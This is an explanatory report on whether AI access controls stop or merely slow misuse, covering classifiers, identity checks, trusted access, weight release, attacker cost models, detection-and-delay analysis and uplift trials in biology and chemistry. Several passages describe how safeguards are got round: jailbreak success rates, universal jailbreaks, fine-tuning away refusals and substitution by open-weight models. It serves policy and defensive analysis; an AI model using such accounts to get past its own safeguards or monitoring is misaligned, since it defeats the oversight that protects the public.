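# Do AI Access Controls Stop Attackers or Slow Them Down?

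## What access controls, uplift and friction are

AI access controls are limits that a developer or government sets on who can use an AI model or what they can get from it. Developers apply them mainly to their most capable models, because a model that can find software flaws for maintainers can also find them for attackers. Security specialists disagree about whether these controls stop attackers or only slow them down.

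The safe industry measures protection as delay. No safe is impenetrable, as Blaze explained in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004); safes differ in how long entry takes, what equipment it needs and how much evidence it leaves. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing body, rates commercial safes on this basis, and its best categories stand for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The class names in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) combine the attacker's tools with the time, so a TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes, while a TXTL-60X6 safe resists torches, explosives and tools for 60 minutes, on both its door and its body. The requirement is lower for gun safes, where the first level in UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* is a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools.

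These tests favour the attacker. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the safe for a TL-15 rating, and the clock runs only while their tools are working. A real burglar would usually need longer. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against force may still take an hour or more to open in the field. But the rating is not a guarantee, because a tool unknown at the time of the test can shorten the job.

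The figures also vary with the kind of entry. The vault doors described in the DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* resist surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 man-hours. They resist covert entry, which leaves traces only an expert would notice, for 30 man-minutes, and forced entry for 10 man-minutes. Blaze points out that for someone storing secrets, finding out promptly about a break-in can matter almost as much as preventing it. US rules on storing controlled drugs, in the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, also require 10 man-minutes of resistance to forced entry and 20 man-hours to manipulation of the lock.

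Part of this carries over to AI. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an account, so the provider can watch for attempts to misuse it as they happen. But a burglar has to open the particular safe that holds the diamonds, whereas a person who wants help from an AI model can often get it from a different one. That may be an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify.

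### The main controls

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's own behaviour and is stored in its weights, so a released model still has it, but anyone who sets out to remove it can do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, found that further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo even methods meant to make a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge.

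Removing dangerous material from the training data acts earlier, by limiting what the model learns. Of all the controls, it holds up best after release, because a model that never learned something has nothing to unlock. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why developers cannot rely on it for everything. The datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of finding all the dangerous material. The method seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Some dangerous knowledge is also what customers pay for. For example, a model that writes good code has much of the knowledge a hacker needs.

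Automatic filters screen the requests going into a model and the answers coming out. Once a model's weights are released, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of two models launched in June, describes filters called classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag some harmless requests. They step in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

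Identity checks and account bans target the person behind the account. They also stop working once a model can be downloaded, because running a downloaded model takes no account. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID, which an outside company, Persona, checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The requirement covers only certain uses, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. OpenAI also asks some users for a copy of their ID, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Bans depend on noticing misuse, which requires records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

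Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. It controls which version of a model each person can use, so it serves no purpose once everyone can download the full version. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations could use the first Mythos model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

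OpenAI widens access more gradually, with three levels for its GPT-5.5 models: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model for people whose authorised work includes attacking systems to test them. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may not resell or share their access, and the models still refuse some of their requests. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a US government "trusted partner" programme through which companies get the most advanced models before the public does.

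Country restrictions limit access by a user's nationality or location. They stop working once a model's weights are released, because files can cross any border. The most drastic case so far came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. These restrictions did not last in that form, and Anthropic now offers Fable 5.2 to all users.

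Every control that works through an account depends on the developer also controlling the model file itself, by withholding the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that releasing the weights is irreversible and that afterwards the developer can no longer watch what people do with the model, update its filters or shut it down.

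### Uplift, friction and prevention

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model than without it. Marginal uplift is how much better they perform it with one particular model than with the best other tools they could use, including other models. The tools that the model is compared against are called the baseline.

Suppose a man who can't read Portuguese inherits a box of letters his grandmother wrote in it. He can understand four letters in ten with a dictionary, eight with a free translation program on his laptop, and nine with the best hosted model. The hosted model's uplift over the dictionary is five letters in ten, and its marginal uplift over the free program is one in ten.

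Suppose the provider of the hosted model starts asking for photo ID, a fee and a two-day wait. If the man pays and waits, he has met friction, which is the money, time, effort and risk of exposure that a control adds for someone who keeps trying. If he wants to read from the letters at a funeral tomorrow and has no other tool, the wait is prevention, because he cannot do what he set out to do. It would also be prevention if he could have waited but lost interest. If he uses the program on his laptop instead, that is substitution, and he loses one letter in ten because of the control. The provider would see an unfinished application in both the prevention and substitution cases, so figures for blocked requests or closed accounts are by themselves weak evidence of attacks prevented.

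### Three kinds of attacker

Whether a wait or fee stops an attacker depends on who they are. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For access controls, it is enough to consider an attacker's skill, money and patience, along with their alternatives, which largely depend on the other three.

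| | Skill | Money | Patience | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | No training or experience in the field | Personal funds | Low; a few failures may end the attempt | Search engines and whatever models are free and easy to use |
| Skilled criminal | Competent in the trade, alone or in a gang | Thousands of dollars or more, which the crime has to earn back | Weeks, if the likely profit justifies them | Criminal tools, other people's accounts, open-weight models |
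| Sophisticated attacker | Expert staff, often with state backing | Large budgets | Months or years | Several routes at once, including doing the work without AI |

The table simplifies a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND uses in its work on the theft of model weights, which Zhang summarises. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its second level is a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. This report counts both that person and the crime syndicates one level up as skilled criminals. Skill is also specific to a field, so an accomplished hacker who turns to biology is a novice there.

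AI companies do not use words like "novice" consistently. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the published safety policies of twelve developers. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, which is more than the word usually implies. Magic, a small developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. Two companies that call a model safe against unskilled attackers may therefore mean quite different people.

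### Three positions

People disagree about whether access controls prevent attacks or mainly make them slower and more expensive, and about how much protection the added delay and expense provide. Much of this disagreement arises because they have different attackers in mind.

Some security specialists think the controls only inconvenience serious attackers. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at an AI security company, criticised the June restrictions on these grounds, as the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. In the terms above, he put Fable's marginal uplift for an attacker at about zero. Anthropic had justified its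 safeguards by the help a model could give beyond other sources, such as internet search engines. Stamos and Anthropic can both be right, because he compared Fable with other models rather than with search engines.

Stamos was objecting to one government order, not to every control, but the reasoning extends further. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by less than a year. Their review also found that skilled attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of hosted models about half the time, though that figure comes from models released up to July 2025, and the success rate had been falling. The argument is most convincing for well-equipped attackers, and less so for people who would struggle to run an open-weight model or to get much out of one.

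On a second view, determined attackers will get through, but cost and delay still offer protection because most attackers run short of money, time or nerve. Anthropic took a similar view when it launched Fable 5. It thinks it probably can't rule out every universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with a model as if its safeguards were absent. It aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers seeking a reward spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

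Delay can also help people who never deal with the attacker. If defenders get a capability first, they have preparation time to repair their systems before the capability becomes available without safeguards. Either way, the delay helps only if someone uses it. A safe that resists a break-in for 15 minutes gives much better protection when an alarm can bring a guard within that time.

The third position is that controls prevent some attacks outright. Anthropic found that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. One of its outside partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using jailbreaks from a set of 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none. A novice who gets nothing from the model and knows of no alternative may well give up. Removing dangerous material from training data also supports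 this position, since it can work even for a model that anyone may download. But Anthropic's tests measured what the model did, and prevention depends on what the person does next. Someone blocked on Fable 5 still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls highly capable, and can also try an open-weight model. How many people stop at that point depends on how much money and effort the next option takes and how good it is.

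## How cost, delay and substitution limit what a control can do

A person who faces an access control can keep using the tool despite it, switch to another tool, work without AI or give up. A simple model assumes that people choose the option with the highest expected net gain, which is the value of success multiplied by its probability, minus the money, time and risk of exposure that the attempt involves. Giving up has a net gain of zero.

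### What a control costs the attacker

Call the gain from the hosted model H and the gain from the best alternative A. The alternatives include giving up, so A is never below zero. Suppose H is larger than A, so that the attacker starts out with the hosted model. A control that adds friction f lowers the gain from the hosted model to H − f and leaves the alternatives as they were. If H − f is still above A, the attacker stays and loses f. If it is below A, the attacker switches and loses H − A, the difference between the two routes. The loss is the smaller of these amounts:

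loss = min(f, H − A)

In this example, an attacker would gain 100 units with the hosted model, 70 with an open-weight model and 40 without AI. The units are invented. The last two rows show what happens when the open-weight model improves.

| Gain from open-weight model | Friction | Gain from hosted model after the control | Attacker's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 80 | Hosted model | 20 |
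| 70 | 200 | −100 | Open-weight model | 30 |
| 95 | 20 | 80 | Open-weight model | 5 |
| 95 | 200 | −100 | Open-weight model | 5 |

Ten times as much friction raises the attacker's loss only from 20 to 30, because they switch to the open-weight model. Once that model offers a net gain of 95, either control reduces the attacker's gain by only 5. The cap on the loss, H − A, is the hosted model's marginal uplift, measured as net gain. A developer can make its own model harder to misuse, but it cannot stop other developers from releasing models that lower the cap.

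The figure for the open-weight model has to include the cost of using it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that downloading a model replaces the provider's fees with spending on computing power, engineering, maintenance and checking. A cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall. These costs are sometimes large. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policies, reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. Someone without that equipment would have to rent it or use a smaller model.

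### Why the attacker's loss differs from the harm avoided

If a visible alarm deters a thief from breaking a $400 car window to steal a $50 radio, the thief loses at most $50 and the owner saves $450. Similarly, what an attacker loses because of an AI access control is a poor measure of the harm the control prevents.

The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divide harm into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. A loss of 30 units can affect these factors in different ways. If the open-weight model is worth less only because it takes three more weeks of work, the attacker may do the same damage three weeks later, though the extra work could also leave time for fewer attacks. If it is worth less because attacks succeed 35% of the time instead of 50%, expected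 damage falls by 30%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends separating the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. An access control can prevent only the added harm that attackers could not cause with other models.

A second attacker would gain 10 units with the hosted model but lose 5 with an open-weight model and 20 without AI. Friction of 20 units makes this attacker give up, which prevents the whole attack even though the attacker loses only the 10 units they would have gained. The same friction reduces the first attacker's gain by 20 units, but that attack still goes ahead. The number of attacks a control prevents therefore depends on how many attackers have a net gain close to zero and no worthwhile alternative.

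Novices are more likely to be in this position because they benefit less from the alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated people.

Commey's calculations also suggest that controlled access is more often the best policy when there is more opportunistic misuse, meaning harm by people who act mainly because access is easy. They compare four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before the public, releasing its weights with safeguards, and releasing them with almost none. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. That share was 2.5% when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its assumed range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The direction of this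 effect is more useful than its size, because the percentages depend heavily on which inputs Commey considered plausible. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range of inputs and in 32.3% with a wider one.

### When delay gives someone time to respond

So far, we have considered delay only as a burden on the attacker. It can also give someone else time to act, and physical security has a well-developed method for working out when it does.

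In the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed a method called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI. It estimates the chance that guards will be alerted early enough to interrupt an intruder. According to *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67* (Sasser, 1977), the guards' response time must be no longer than the time the intruder still needs when the alarm sounds.

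Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, analyzed the case of a saboteur in a guarded building. The intruder needs an average of 10.6 minutes to get from the boundary fence to vital equipment, and the guards take four minutes to respond. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of spotting the intruder with 7.6 minutes still to go. Sensors on two locked doors each have a 97% chance of detecting the intruder, but the first sounds the alarm with only 3.6 minutes left and the second with only six seconds left. Messages reach the guards 90% of the time.

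The guards have a 35% chance of interrupting this intruder. Most of that comes from the unreliable camera, because the two door sensors, though reliable, usually give the alarm too late. By themselves, the door sensors would give an 11% chance, which is above zero only because the times vary a little. If the camera detected the intruder 80% of the time, the overall chance would rise to 75%. Keeping the original camera and halving the guards' response time would raise it to 91%, because an alarm at the first door would then come early enough.

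The intruder spends the first two minutes getting through the fence. If the fence took an hour instead, the guards' chance would still be 35%, because nobody yet knows that anything is wrong, unless the longer delay persuaded the intruder not to try. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, state that delay helps the guards only after detection, and that detection helps only if enough delay follows it. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's path at which an alarm still leaves enough time. Garcia (2007), in *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems, 2nd Edition*, likewise treats detection, delay and response as parts of one system.

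Like the guards, a provider that monitors a hosted model has to notice misuse and cut off the user before they get the help they need. Making everyone wait two days for an account does not give the provider more time to respond to a particular attacker, because the wait ends before the provider has noticed anything. With an open-weight model, the provider gets no alarm, however long the attacker takes to set the model up.

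Some security measures do not rely on detecting an attacker. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Garcia told Purvis (2013) that a shop 20 minutes from the nearest police needs more than 20 minutes of delay, but that the owner could also empty the till at night. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data has a similar advantage, since it does not depend on catching anyone.

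### One-off and renewing delays

Defenders can also use a delay without detecting any particular attacker. When a powerful hosted model launches, they can see what open-weight models will probably be able to do later. Suppose attackers have to wait six months for an open-weight equivalent. Defenders who can repair their systems in four months will finish in time, but if repairs take eight, attackers will have two months to use the new capability against unrepaired systems.

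An access control delays attackers' access to a given capability, and that delay ends for good once they have it. But if developers keep releasing better hosted models before open-weight models catch up, attackers who rely on open-weight models stay behind, and defenders get more time to prepare with each generation.

But attackers still become more capable even if open-weight models stay a fixed time behind hosted ones. Suppose an attacker's gain from each kind of model rises by five units a month, and open-weight models stay six months behind. Over a year, the gain from the best hosted model rises from 100 to 160, and the gain from the best open-weight model rises from 70 to 130. A control that makes the attacker switch to the open-weight model reduces their gain by 30 units at both the start and the end of the year, but by the end the open-weight model is more useful to them than the hosted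 model was at the start. The lag protects people only if defenders keep up with each generation of models, and it may shrink. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities, according to Commey.

Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight release. Commey's model of a one-off delay also includes theft, independent development, buying access through intermediaries and training a copy on a hosted model's answers. An attacker has a substitute as soon as any of these routes succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, their rates add up. With three routes that would each take three years on average, the average wait for a substitute is one year. Closing one route raises it only to 18 months.

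Defenders without access also have to look for substitutes. In Commey's main example, well-resourced attackers find one after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a restriction could delay the defenders it is meant to protect for longer than it delays well-resourced attackers. Opportunistic attackers, who may have no substitute, could stay locked out until the developer releases the model.

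One way to avoid delaying defenders is to give some of them the model first. They get a head start only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year period works about 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because attackers usually find a substitute first. If defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, as in Commey's main example, a one-year period works about 70% of the time. Faster repairs may therefore be worth more than longer restrictions.

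### Turning the effort of defeating safeguards into a risk estimate

To use any of this, a developer needs to know how much friction its safeguards create. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure that friction and convert it into expected harm. Its example concerns a hosted assistant and novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

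The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent a route to large-scale harm. It then pays testers, according to their results, to try to get the assistant to fulfil those requests despite its safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes and how many requests the assistant fulfils, and it grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Real bans would repeatedly interrupt the test, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long the penalty should be. The result is a curve, E(r), which gives the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

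Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long people keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time. The expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and w(t) describes how attempts are distributed by length. If a person can use Q answers a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The chance of success at the end is the same in both cases, but fewer people keep going long enough to get there. To find the assistant's uplift, the developer subtracts the harm expected if there were no assistant.

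Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

| Route | Days needed | People who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| No AI | 120 | 4 | 0.4 |

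The safeguards prevent four of the five expected successes, and the assistant's remaining uplift is 0.6 successes a year. If the work took 45 days with an open-weight model, and 30 people would keep at it that long, they would use that model instead of the safeguarded assistant. The expected number of successes would then be three, so the safeguards would prevent two instead of four.

The biggest weakness of Clymer and colleagues' model for judging access controls is that it leaves out this kind of switching. They compare having the assistant with having no AI assistant, and they assume that novices make the same requests in the same order however long the safeguards delay them. Taken literally, their equations imply that very strong safeguards could reduce the risk below its level without any assistant, even though people could ignore the assistant.

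They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but an easy-to-use AI model might tempt more people to try, and a well-known control might deter some. The number is also hard to estimate. Wyss (2022), a risk specialist at Sandia, notes that the probability of an attack depends on whether some known or unknown group will exist in a given period and decide that an attack is worthwhile. Wyss thinks risk can be calculated this way, but that the result is unlikely to help in managing it. The model's estimate of the share of harm that safeguards prevent is more dependable than its estimate of total harm. In the example above, safeguards prevent four-fifths of the successes whether 100 people try or 1,000, provided that the safeguards don't change how many people try.

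A third weak assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The estimate may be too high because it leaves out the fear of being reported to the police, or too low because it leaves out any confidence that a capable assistant gives someone who would otherwise not have started. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. They call their work a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

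In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month therefore has two months to notice the jailbreak. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings. Clymer and colleagues say their approach works poorly where someone could do serious harm within days or with only a few requests.

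### Attackers who misjudge costs, act on impulse or stick to familiar tools

The formula for the attacker's loss assumes that attackers know what each option is worth and choose the best one. Suppose the first attacker, who could gain 70 units with an open-weight model, has never heard of such models and wrongly believes that working without AI is a waste of time. A strong control makes this person give up, and they lose 100 units instead of 30. Another attacker might expect to defeat the safeguards in an evening, spend weeks on them and then switch anyway, and would also lose more than 30 units. The cap therefore applies to well-informed attackers, and controls can do more against badly informed ones. That extra protection may not last, because one conversation or news article can correct the mistake.

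Overconfidence makes friction less of a deterrent. A novice who stands to lose 20 units but expects to gain 50 will put up with friction that would make a more realistic person stop. A control can stop even people who would profit from a crime, if they can't pay the upfront costs. Someone who expects to gain $100,000 may be unable to find the $5,000 needed to start.

Even a short delay can matter when someone is acting on impulse. In the formula, a three-day wait is only a small burden, but a person acting in anger may no longer want to go ahead after three days. Waiting periods for gun buyers rest partly on this idea. This effect probably matters less for attacks that take weeks of work, because someone acting on impulse is likely to drop those anyway.

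Some people are harder to deter than the formula suggests. Garcia told Purvis that very motivated or mentally unstable attackers may not make logical decisions, so a site should not rely on deterrence. A locked door still slows such people down. Garcia also pointed out that a deterred intruder may attack somewhere else, which protects the first site without making society safer. Misuse of an AI provider's model could likewise fall because attackers have gone elsewhere. Whitehead and colleagues leave deterrence out of their method because it is so hard to measure.

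Some people stay on a hosted model out of habit, even when switching would leave them better off. Others stay because switching takes money or effort, such as buying equipment or learning new software. If switching takes away 10 units of value, the open-weight model is worth 60 to the first attacker instead of 70, and the most they can lose to a control rises from 30 to 40. But they lose those 10 units only once, so for the next attack the limit returns to 30, and the attacker is already using a model that the provider cannot monitor.

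## What trials show about the help a capable model gives

A control on a hosted model can remove at most the help the model would have given. Uplift trials measure that help most directly. In these trials, researchers give a model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group and set both the same task. In most trials so far, the group without the model could use the internet but no AI, so the results do not show how much more the model helps than other models would.

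Testing a real attack would be unethical, so trial participants do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills, or they answer questions and write plans that specialists grade.

Two early trials, both published in 2024, found that models gave little help. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. The plans were about equally workable, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students, and found no statistically significant effect, meaning chance could easily explain the differences. The models in both trials are now several generations old.

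For some time, few developers ran trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial from only one, Anthropic, with eight to ten people in each group.

### Laboratory trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well the filters worked.

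Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. Three of them formed the core, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site gives the completion rates in its own summary:

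| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people with models finished and five without them did, which is no evidence that the models made people worse at the task. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

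The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

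The models' benefits are easier to see in how participants progressed through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without on 21 of them. People with models also finished core task A about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. Their success rate on that task was higher too, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

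Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the main measure proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance. Still, the estimate is in the same direction as the progress data, and together they suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help.

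In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, a model appeared to help more, but the evidence is much weaker. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the model group about a quarter of the time.

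After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with the model and, by the paper's counts, two of five without it, though the paper gives three elsewhere. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their work a pilot and draw no conclusion about the size of the effect. They also think the task was too easy to separate the groups well, whereas Active Site's was too hard.

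### Written and computer-based trials with novices

Written tasks have produced much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices for the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Ten novices with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long computer task, either with models or without.

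Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The improvement is large, but novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong.

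Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The amount of help depended on what people already had. In one long task, participants received the main scientific paper they needed, and those with models scored slightly lower than those without, at 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models would have been more useful if participants had needed to find the paper themselves. However, they mistakenly left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result is only suggestive.

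The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. But on a very difficult set of short-answer questions, novices with models did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone.

Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards. Almost 90% of participants given models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This suggests the safeguards rarely interfered with these tasks, but it is a weak test of them because participants were answering set questions rather than pursuing an attack, and some may not have mentioned refusals.

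Gupta and colleagues ran a larger trial for Amazon, with 527 people who had little or no relevant training. Participants wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had an unreleased model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third wrote plans with the search engine and later revised them with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

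Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The model helped people revise the practical side of chemical plans, but not the science. Because the standard is strict, a smaller benefit in the other three fields could have gone uncounted.

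Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the field. So a model can give expert-quality instruction without making a novice's plan much better. After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This suggests that safeguards can remove help that a trial detects, at least while people use the model through its provider.

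### Trials with trained scientists

Developers report some of their trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, Anthropic describes a trial with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure that other scientists had published. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

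Six biologists had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better plans than the internet-only group. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 in the Opus 4.6 group. But nobody produced a complete plan, and the best one had two critical errors.

If attackers can use Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, the restriction withholds only the 2.3-error difference between the two models, not the whole improvement over the internet. Even that difference is uncertain. In an earlier trial, ten biologists with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. This could be because they had four days instead of three, but with groups this small, it could also be because of who took part.

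Anthropic tested a later model, Mythos 5, with PhD chemists. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, though a comparison group of three is too small to estimate the uplift reliably. The plans looked plausible but had practical problems that the model could not solve. In a separate biological exercise, five teams of three all had the model, and every plan had critical gaps. Because that exercise had no comparison group, it can't show how much of the teams' progress was due to the model.

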